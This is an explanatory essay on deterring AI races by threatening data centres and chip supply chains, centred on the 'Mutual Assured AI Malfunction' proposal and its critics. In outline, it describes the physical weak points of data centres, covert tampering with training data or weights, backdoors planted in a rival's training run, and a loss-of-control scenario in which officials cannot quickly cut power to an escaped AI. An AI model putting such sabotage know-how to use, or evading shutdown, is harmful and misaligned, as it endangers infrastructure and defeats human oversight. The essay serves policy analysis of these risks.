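# Attacks on data centres and AI supply chains as a basis for deterrence

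## What AI systems physically depend on, and what deterrence requires

AI systems depend on computer chips, the buildings that house them, and the power lines, cooling plant and cables that keep them working. A state that can damage this equipment, or stop a rival from buying more of it, can slow the rival's AI work and interrupt everyday services that share the same buildings. Some strategists think the threat of such disruption can deter states from actions such as racing for AI dominance or starting a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named one version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Data centres were attacked in two wars in 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf and when Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres.

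Whether threats to attack data centres or cut off AI supply chains deter anyone depends partly on what the target would lose, and partly on what makes threats effective in general.

### From a model back to its inputs

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the weights to fit a large body of text, images and computer code. No single supplier could withhold this data because it comes from so many places, especially the open web. The concern is tampering, since someone who slips material into the training data may change how the finished model behaves. But the world relies on one to three companies at several stages of hardware production, and whoever controls such a stage, called a chokepoint, can cut others off.

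The calculations run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Gizmodo, a technology news site, puts Nvidia's share of the AI GPU market at about 90 per cent, which excludes the non-GPU chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Nvidia relies on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and chiefly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the pure foundry market at 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 per cent for Samsung of South Korea and 5 per cent for SMIC of China. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a separate estimate by the market researcher TrendForce, which is close to Counterpoint's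 73 per cent for the same quarter. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44 per cent in 2026 of a more broadly defined market, which includes companies that manufacture chips of their own design. All these figures combine AI chips with simpler ones for cars and washing machines, so they probably understate how far AI in particular depends on TSMC.

TSMC depends in turn on a Dutch company, ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. These machines project a pattern on to silicon with light of very short wavelength. According to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing*, ASML aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines (just over one a week) in 2026, 36 per cent more than the year before.

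A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Three companies share this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron of the United States 18. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15. The market is concentrated, but buyers have alternative suppliers, unlike buyers of EUV machines.

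The last factory step is advanced packaging, which mounts processor and memory close together on one base. TSMC also does this, using a method it calls CoWoS. Zeng reports that TSMC had raised its capacity target to 125,000 wafers (discs of silicon that each carry many chips) a month by March 2026. Serious trouble in Taiwan would therefore disrupt AI developers' chip supply at two stages at once, which is why some people think the island's factories discourage war.

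Finished chips go into data centres. The research group Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a group of nearby buildings, usually less than ten kilometres apart, that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest by electrical power in November 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, at about 1,037 megawatts for the computing equipment alone. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee followed with about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and reckons that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The top two could therefore easily be in the wrong order, but errors of that size would not change the overall scale.

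Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, and estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent as much. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). An attack aimed at one AI developer would therefore often destroy another company's property, and perhaps the work of other tenants.

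Every megawatt of data-centre load requires substations, high-voltage lines and cooling systems (FPRI, *Data Centers at Risk*, 2025). Under Epoch's default assumptions, cooling and other overheads typically add between 20 and 40 per cent to the peak power that the computers themselves need. The developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own power supply, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Leaving the public grid would protect these campuses from failures elsewhere on it, but would also give attackers a power station to target. Data centres also depend on fibre-optic cables, some of them under the sea, to send and receive data.

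A government can use chokepoints in this chain, such as EUV machines, to cut off a rival's supply without force, but only if it has authority over the supplier. The effect is slow, because chips already installed keep running. Anyone with the means to reach a data centre, at the other end of the chain, can attack it, and the loss is immediate.

### Why data centres are exposed

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes data centres' exposure to their size, fixed location and integrated systems. An ordinary data centre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet, but AI sites can be far bigger. The original plan for Stargate UAE, a campus in the United Arab Emirates, covered ten square miles. Defenders have to protect a site's whole area from air attack or leave part of it exposed.

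Data centres are also hard to protect because most are above ground and, unlike bombers, cannot be flown to safety. Secrecy helps little, because a research group can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in commercial satellite images.

Because a data centre's systems are integrated, an attacker can disable it without destroying the servers. The loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster of computers offline, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* also identifies fire suppression and access control as weak points. Damage also spreads from one system to another. In the Gulf, water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage after the drone strikes. In Russia, soot may have reached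 the electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Repair times and the benefits of hardening vary considerably from site to site.

All data centres share these weaknesses, but the consequences of a strike depend on what the site does. A cloud site stores data and runs software for many customers, so one strike harms every organisation that relies on it, as Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* points out. The public soon notices, because payments fail and maps stop loading. But much of this work can be moved elsewhere. Ukraine moved critical government and banking workloads abroad in 2022, while Russia kept its own at home, and DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) concludes that Russia is now more exposed than Ukraine.

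By contrast, if an AI training site goes offline, the public may not notice, but the owner loses time on a future model and chips that are hard to replace. Training is also harder to move elsewhere, because training clusters concentrate so much computing power in so few places, as University of the Built Environment's *‘The cloud is physical’* notes. A copy of the data is no use without another cluster to run it on. Many sites, including two of the damaged Russian ones, do both kinds of work. A large site can run many tasks at once, so outsiders can't tell from its size how much of it is being used to train a new model.

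### Punishment, denial, compellence and prevention

Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening to retaliate for it. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to destroy much of Soviet society if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack. Retaliating would not have stopped the attack, so the threat could work only if Soviet leaders expected the United States to carry it out.

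Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed. NATO would deter Russia in this way if its forces in the Baltic states were strong enough to halt an invasion. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, reports that some classic theorists think denial is more persuasive than deterrence by punishment. A rival can see the defences, but it has to guess whether the other side means to punish.

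Compellence uses a threat or limited harm to make a rival change or stop something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the same chapter, he describes how French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the threat worked. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the threatener has to act first, set a deadline and make clear how much change is enough.

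A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling calls such action brute force and distinguishes it from coercion, which has to work through the victim's choices. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but coercion relies on the power to hurt, which Schelling says is "most successful when held in reserve".

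Threats against data centres can fall under any of these headings. Warning a state that its banks will lose their cloud services if it invades is a threat of punishment. Warning that no training run aimed at superintelligence will be allowed to finish is closer to denial, even though it relies on sabotage rather than defence. Once the run has begun, the same warning becomes compellence, which brings difficulties over deadlines. Destroying the data centre without warning is a preventive attack, which may buy time but deters only if the victim takes it as a warning about the next attempt.

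### What a deterrent threat needs

The most obvious requirement for deterrence is the capability to attack, which the exposure of data centres seems to provide. Deterrence depends on the rival's estimate of that capability, so a method of sabotage that the rival has never suspected cannot influence its plans.

The target also has to know which act will bring the response. Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect other countries from attack, and four further cases in depth. They found no failure where the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intent. This is encouraging for clear red lines in general, but less so for AI, because computing capacity grows gradually, while an army crosses a border at a recognisable place. Schelling illustrates the problem of enforcing a limit against gradual steps with a child who has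 been told to stay out of the water. The child puts their feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel.

A red line does little to deter a rival if nobody can tell when the rival has crossed it. The best evidence on detection comes from research on crime. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a review of that research, stresses that deterrence requires surveillance, because people have to think they are likely to be caught. It concludes that the perceived certainty of punishment matters more than any other factor. The effect may be weaker for governments than for individuals, but the same logic applies to a state that believes it can hide a training run.

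Credibility is the target's belief that the threatener would carry out the threat. It weakens when the target can retaliate, and a threatening state with large data centres of its own has a lot to lose in an exchange of attacks. Credibility also depends on the size of the threat. Schelling argues that a state can set a tripwire that would cause a disaster far out of proportion to what it protects, because if the tripwire works, it never goes off. A threat of the same size is much less believable when it is used for compellence, which means making the other side act. The threatener must then be able to bear starting the harm and keeping it up.

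Deterrence requires an assurance as well as a threat, and people forget the assurance more often. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will keep him alive. A state that expects an attack on its data centres whatever it does has no reason to hold back and some reason to hurry. Mazarr and colleagues similarly conclude from their cases that aggressors act out of desperation more often than opportunism, and that successful deterrence has typically included some compromise. Their evidence concerns invasions, but a government that fears a rival will reach superintelligence first looks much like a desperate aggressor.

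Vulnerability meets only the first of these conditions. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that violence can coerce only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving way. A data centre's being undefended does not ensure either, because its owner may never have heard a threat, may doubt it, or may see no way to satisfy the other side. Even a threat the owner believes may fail, because leaders weigh the risks of acting against the risks of holding back. If they think restraint means permanent inferiority, losing a few buildings can seem the smaller risk. Vulnerability can also tempt the other side to strike early, while the target is poorly defended. Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres even though, by DIESL's account, it was the more exposed party.

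## The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The paper argues that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and that a state will not bid for AI dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Ordinary competition in AI would continue, and the paper recommends that the United States build more chip factories, partly because of the danger to Taiwan.

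### From fear of a monopoly to restraint

The argument begins with what one state could do if it alone controlled a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons currently protect a weaker power from a stronger one, because the weaker power can still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues think a superintelligence might find ways to prevent retaliation, such as effective missile defence or a method of tracking submarines. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise the speed at which new weapons would arrive more than any particular weapon. They also think promises would reassure nobody, and that Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

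*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) points out that American and Chinese developers are probably only months apart. A lead of months does not seem enough for world domination, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it could grow through an intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development". A country whose AI systems did all the research could move so far ahead of one that still relied on people that nobody could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of doing a decade's research in a year or a month.

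It is less clear what a state would gain from such a lead. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. Other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. If Fearon is right, states could survive a rival's superintelligence, however unpleasant, and would have much less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

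A developer might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger every country, including the developer's allies. A rival therefore has grounds for sabotage whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong, without having to work out the developer's intentions. Fearon's objection doesn't undermine this part of the argument. But governments must believe in the danger before it can motivate them, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja are less worried about this, since spies and military hackers already have the job of preparing to disrupt a rival's technology.

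Rivals' fear of an AI project would deter nobody unless they could act on that fear. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could do a lot to disrupt the project, at a small fraction of what it costs. Its hardware is worth billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to hide. Security at most AI developers is lax. A state that can't reach the buildings may still be able to hold up the supply of chips for months or years. The developer has to protect all of this because a saboteur needs only one weakness.

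The developer could try to close the gaps, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would run out of time. Burying a frontier data centre would take years longer and be extremely expensive, if it worked at all, and a rival could attack during construction. Strict vetting would exclude many good researchers, some because they have family in rival countries. The premise is that protection would be too slow, not that it is impossible. A state that eventually protected its project but lost its lead by doing so would have defeated the purpose of racing.

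A rational leader who accepts all this expects to spend a fortune on something that a rival will disable, and so holds back. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that the threat of intervention might be enough without any sabotage. States would need a shared understanding of their position, but not a treaty. One frightened and capable rival is enough to deter the others, so no coalition would be needed.

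The last step of the argument, that a state expecting sabotage will hold back, is the weakest. Holding back would leave the state without a superintelligence just as sabotage would, so some leaders may prefer to gamble. The two leading contenders, the United States and China, may also doubt each other's threats because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

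### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions, beginning with espionage. Spies find out what a project is for, how far it has got and where it is weak. Governments already spy on one another, so this carries little risk of war. The more severe actions all depend on espionage, because a state with poor intelligence may attack the wrong project, or attack the right one too late.

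The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker interferes with the data, the weights or the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer may blame bad luck for a poor result, which makes retaliation unlikely but also makes the sabotage less effective as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't require attribution, since a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. That seems right as long as developers know that sabotage happens, since a developer that blames its own engineers has no new reason to fear it.

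In an overt cyberattack, the attacker openly disrupts infrastructure such as a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. This delays the victim's work and shows the victim that someone is willing to attack without hiding it.

If that fails, a state may consider a kinetic strike on the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will probably be unnecessary, but they don't rule it out, because some leaders may judge a rival's dominance, or its loss of control, to be the greater danger. Such strikes have since happened in a different kind of conflict. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three Yandex data centres, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

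The top rung of the ladder is wider hostilities, in which the state threatens things unrelated to AI or falls back on the escalation plans it already has for other conflicts. By then the two sides are fighting, or about to fight, an ordinary war.

The ladder is attractive because states would rely mainly on its lower rungs, such as quiet sabotage and cyberattacks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who favour deterrence over racing, worry that this may not last. AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that these methods stop working. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. For much the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack. But that advice gives developers a reason to improve their defences, which could make cyberattacks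 ineffective sooner.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to remain stable on its own. They want each side to make its escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a cooling system for the start of a general war. Each state's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge, meaning that every state knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest linking the more severe threats to especially risky work, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a rival determined to continue might at least choose a safer method. None of this would restrain an extremist group, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track AI chips and stop smuggling.

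"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends building large AI data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people and so be easier to order, which makes the threat more credible and the attack more tempting. Distance would not protect the customers of any cloud services that the site also ran.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states deliberately leave their most valuable data centres exposed. They take the idea from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might feel free to attack first, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable. A fortified data centre, or even a rumour of one, could similarly alarm rivals and might provoke an early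 attack, because it would suggest that its owner meant to build superintelligence whatever anyone else did.

The analogy with the ABM Treaty is imperfect. The treaty left cities exposed, but both superpowers still hid their submarines and hardened their silos, and those protected weapons made retaliation certain. Under MAIM, the exposed asset is the AI project that each side might want to use. A data centre left open to attack by rivals is also open to attack by others. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, and consider keeping out a superpower much less important. That distinction is easier to maintain when protecting model weights from theft than when protecting buildings from drones.

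Inspection would let states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots for customers, which a nervous rival might otherwise attack by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand access. They compare inspection with the Treaty on Open Skies, whose members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Since no government or company wants foreign inspectors reading its code, they suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules. They admit this is speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and neither is likely to accept one built by the other.

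The proposal mentions joint off-switches only in passing. Several states would share the means of halting a project, so that a worried rival could stop it without breaking anything. States would find it hard to agree on who may use the switch, and governments can't yet do the equivalent within their own borders. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped control. Even if they could, backup generators might keep the system running. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

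### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Nuclear retaliation comes after the event that both sides fear, whereas a response under MAIM has to come before the feared event, which is the completion of a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption, though "preventive attack" is more exact.

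*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a small model that helps to explain why the timing matters. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike. With probability $\pi$ the strike disarms the enemy and wins a prize worth $V$. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, at a cost of $D$. The state also pays $I$ to make the attempt. It breaks even when

$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0,$$

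which means that the prize has to be worth at least

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With the invented values $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, a strike that is 90 per cent certain to disarm the enemy is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is 1 per cent, the prize must exceed 10,000. Submarines that can survive a surprise attack keep $\pi$ very low, so neither side has much reason to strike first and both can wait.

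*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, and assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. Because the loser has no second strike, waiting is no longer safe, which the paper treats as a failure of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues start from much the same fear and conclude that the threat has to take effect earlier. If Fearon is right about countermeasures, both make the same mistake, because the loser would keep its nuclear weapons.

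Because MAIM requires acting early, a state enforcing it has to judge how close a rival's research is to a result that nobody has seen before. Jason Ross Arnold sets out this difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Under MAD, a retaliating state knows it has been attacked, barring a false alarm. MAIM also threatens far less harm than nuclear destruction, so rivals are more likely to believe the threat but also better able to bear the harm. MAD fails if anyone carries out the threat, whereas MAIM could survive a good deal of low-level sabotage and might even need some to stay credible.

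Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't have to last as long as MAD has. They hope it will hold off a destabilising superintelligence for some years, until states can build a system they can verify.

### The strategies that the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as better than three other approaches. One is a hands-off approach, which would impose no testing requirements on AI developers, let anyone buy chips and allow companies to publish powerful models openly. Its supporters say that regulation would let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this approach would also supply rivals and terrorists, and they don't regard it as a serious security policy. The White House has since gone slightly further than the hands-off approach. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes a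 voluntary scheme under which federal reviewers may see a new model up to 30 days early.

A moratorium would halt development, either at once or when tests revealed a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want those abilities, and that without verification or the threat of force each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. They think it would have worked technically at the time, but concede that the political will did not exist.

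Whether that will could develop depends on the incentives states face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a pause collapses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) draws on earlier work by Katzke and Futerman, who instead describe the race as a trust dilemma. If racing risks a great-power war or a superintelligence that nobody controls, each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. Good inspection could then sustain a moratorium without much need for threats. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would still demand a way to stop cheating, and they see deterrence as a route to such an agreement. The two positions overlap, since both require chip tracking and inspectors.

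*Superintelligence Strategy* argues hardest against the monopoly strategy, in which one country tries to reach superintelligence first and keep it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites would spot the site and that China would not wait for the United States to succeed or to lose control. This reply relies on MAIM's premise that China would attack an American data centre, so anyone who doubts that premise will not find it conclusive. The paper makes a stronger argument about staffing, which is that a secret programme would struggle to recruit enough of the best researchers, because many have ties to rival countries and others would fail a security check.

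### A description of the world or a plan for it

Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about whether MAIM exists. They write in the abstract that it "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, in the summary that states are "already approaching" something like MAD, and in an answer to a likely question that MAIM "may soon exist". They also advise governments on how to maintain it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the paper as "a call to action", which is odd if MAIM already exists.

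Showing that MAIM describes the world would require evidence that governments fear a rival's superintelligence and could disable the project, and that developers or their governments expect sabotage and have changed their plans because of it. The evidence that governments could disable a project is reasonably good, but the evidence that developers or their governments expect this is poor, at least in public. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, which under MAIM should provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't suggest that he expects sabotage. They also think that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but fear of American sabotage is only one possible reason. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety concerns when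 they slowed their work in 2026, and resumed after adding safeguards.

A lack of known attacks could mean that deterrence works, that no project has yet alarmed a rival enough to provoke an attack, or that the sabotage was covert. The best evidence that deterrence works would be records or testimony from officials who delayed or redesigned a project because they expected an attack. Historians got most of that kind of material about the Cold War after it ended.

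The advice needs a different kind of evidence, on whether clear escalation ladders, exposed data centres and inspections make war less likely. Arms-control history, war games with real officials and trials of the inspection technology can help. The advice could be sound even if nobody fears sabotage today, but governments would then have to create the threat first, by preparing attacks on one another's data centres and making sure that everyone knew. That might start the panic that the other measures are supposed to prevent.

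## Would the threat be seen, believed and carried out in time?

MAIM can restrain a state only if that state expects a rival to notice its project in time, be willing to attack it and do enough damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual sabotage as a possible default for the great powers, but says its stability depends on each side seeing enough of the other's work and having the means to disrupt it. Critics doubt that the United States and China would meet these conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of these critics in September 2025, and researchers at RAND and elsewhere have continued the debate since.

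### What a rival can see

Chips and data centres are the easiest parts of an AI project to count. In his article for AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that relying on this count can mislead a government. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. The United States might also miss progress that came from a better algorithm or a way of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers had on their leading models. It surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations.

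By counting chips, a rival can therefore learn something about what a developer could attempt, but much less about how far the developer has got. Testing the models on sale doesn't help much either. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. But if Axios could find this out, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

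Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that a frightened state with bad intelligence might attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, which at least recommends inspections. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. A state that has promised to attack dangerous projects also has more occasions to act on mistaken intelligence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify starting a war.

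MAIM also depends on how fast AI progresses. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could be over before anyone had understood it, while Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that slow progress would also be a problem for MAIM, because if rivals can keep up, nobody gains a decisive lead and nobody has much reason to attack.

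Arnold expects China to track American AI progress more easily than the United States can track China's, because security at American developers is lax and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but they have close ties to the state and are probably much harder to infiltrate. American officials would therefore have to guess more, and a government may assume the worst when it has to guess about what it sees as a threat to its existence. Spying also raises suspicion, because an agent checking on a rival's progress looks just like one stealing its methods.

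### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line, the intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he also warns of "salami slicing", in which developers approach the line in small steps, like Schelling's child edging into the water. Companies already use AI for part of their research and will use it for more. Rendall and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion may already be in its early stages, given the importance of coding agents in AI engineering.

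A government could draw the line earlier, at the creation of a model capable of AI research. But a model that is very good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, so a developer could cross the line while building an ordinary product. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that they keep finding ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement from outside the company.

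Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney mentions that NATO has no exact rule about when it will shoot at Russian aircraft in its airspace, but Russia would probably send them further in if it knew that NATO would never shoot.

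These comparisons help MAIM less than they seem to. A blackout or an intruding aircraft is visible to both sides, and the defender can judge how serious it was. When a company hands another tenth of its research over to AI systems, outsiders see nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a threshold as poorly defined as "AGI" would not work, and they rely on continuing talks between governments to clarify vague lines. Such talks may now be possible. According to the Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

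Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis notes, however, that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

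He prefers to set the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Other states can observe both, and they would have years rather than weeks to respond. But everyone would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, including states that had no thought of dominance. Arnold's example of DeepSeek also suggests that the permitted number of chips would have to keep falling if better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

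### How much an attack would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres or move the work to others. Spreading a training run over many sites would make it even harder to stop. Abecassis says that tampering with a run may achieve even less, because developers track a model's performance closely and can go back to a version saved before the damage. On physical attacks, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

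Abecassis has seen tabletop exercises in which people play the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample is small. The outcome of a game also depends on what its designers and referees think sabotage can do.

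The record of cyberattacks gives the sceptics some support. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. A shortage of human experts has limited them most, and he expects AI to ease that shortage. If he is right, a state could now do more to a rival's data centres than past cases suggest, although defenders will have the same help.

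Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a superintelligence. A developer that has to protect itself spends money and time on security instead of research. If it refuses to negotiate and fortifies its data centres after several warnings, its rivals also learn something about its intentions.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Delaney treats six months as the minimum delay from a successful campaign of sabotage, which would be enough for China to catch up but would matter little if the lead were three years. Abecassis counts his games as evidence against MAIM because nobody stopped. But if both sides slow down and neither pulls away, the result is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for in the short term.

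Sabotage could also make a finished model less useful. Delaney suggests that China might hide a backdoor (a secret way of making the model misbehave) in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to use the model with their weapons, and most of the feared advantage lies in military use.

### Whether a nuclear power would dare

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre is an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who had read it might prefer the uncertain, distant risk of American dominance to the immediate risk of nuclear war. Launching missiles at a data centre, unlike training a model, is also neither normal nor legal. And because much of the economy runs on the same infrastructure,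 the victim may see a limited attack as the start of a larger one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change to fit strategy. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, but governments later accepted it. In their view, a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. The argument is reasonable if other governments see the bid the same way. But escalation depends most on the victim's view, and a government whose data centre has just been destroyed is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor.

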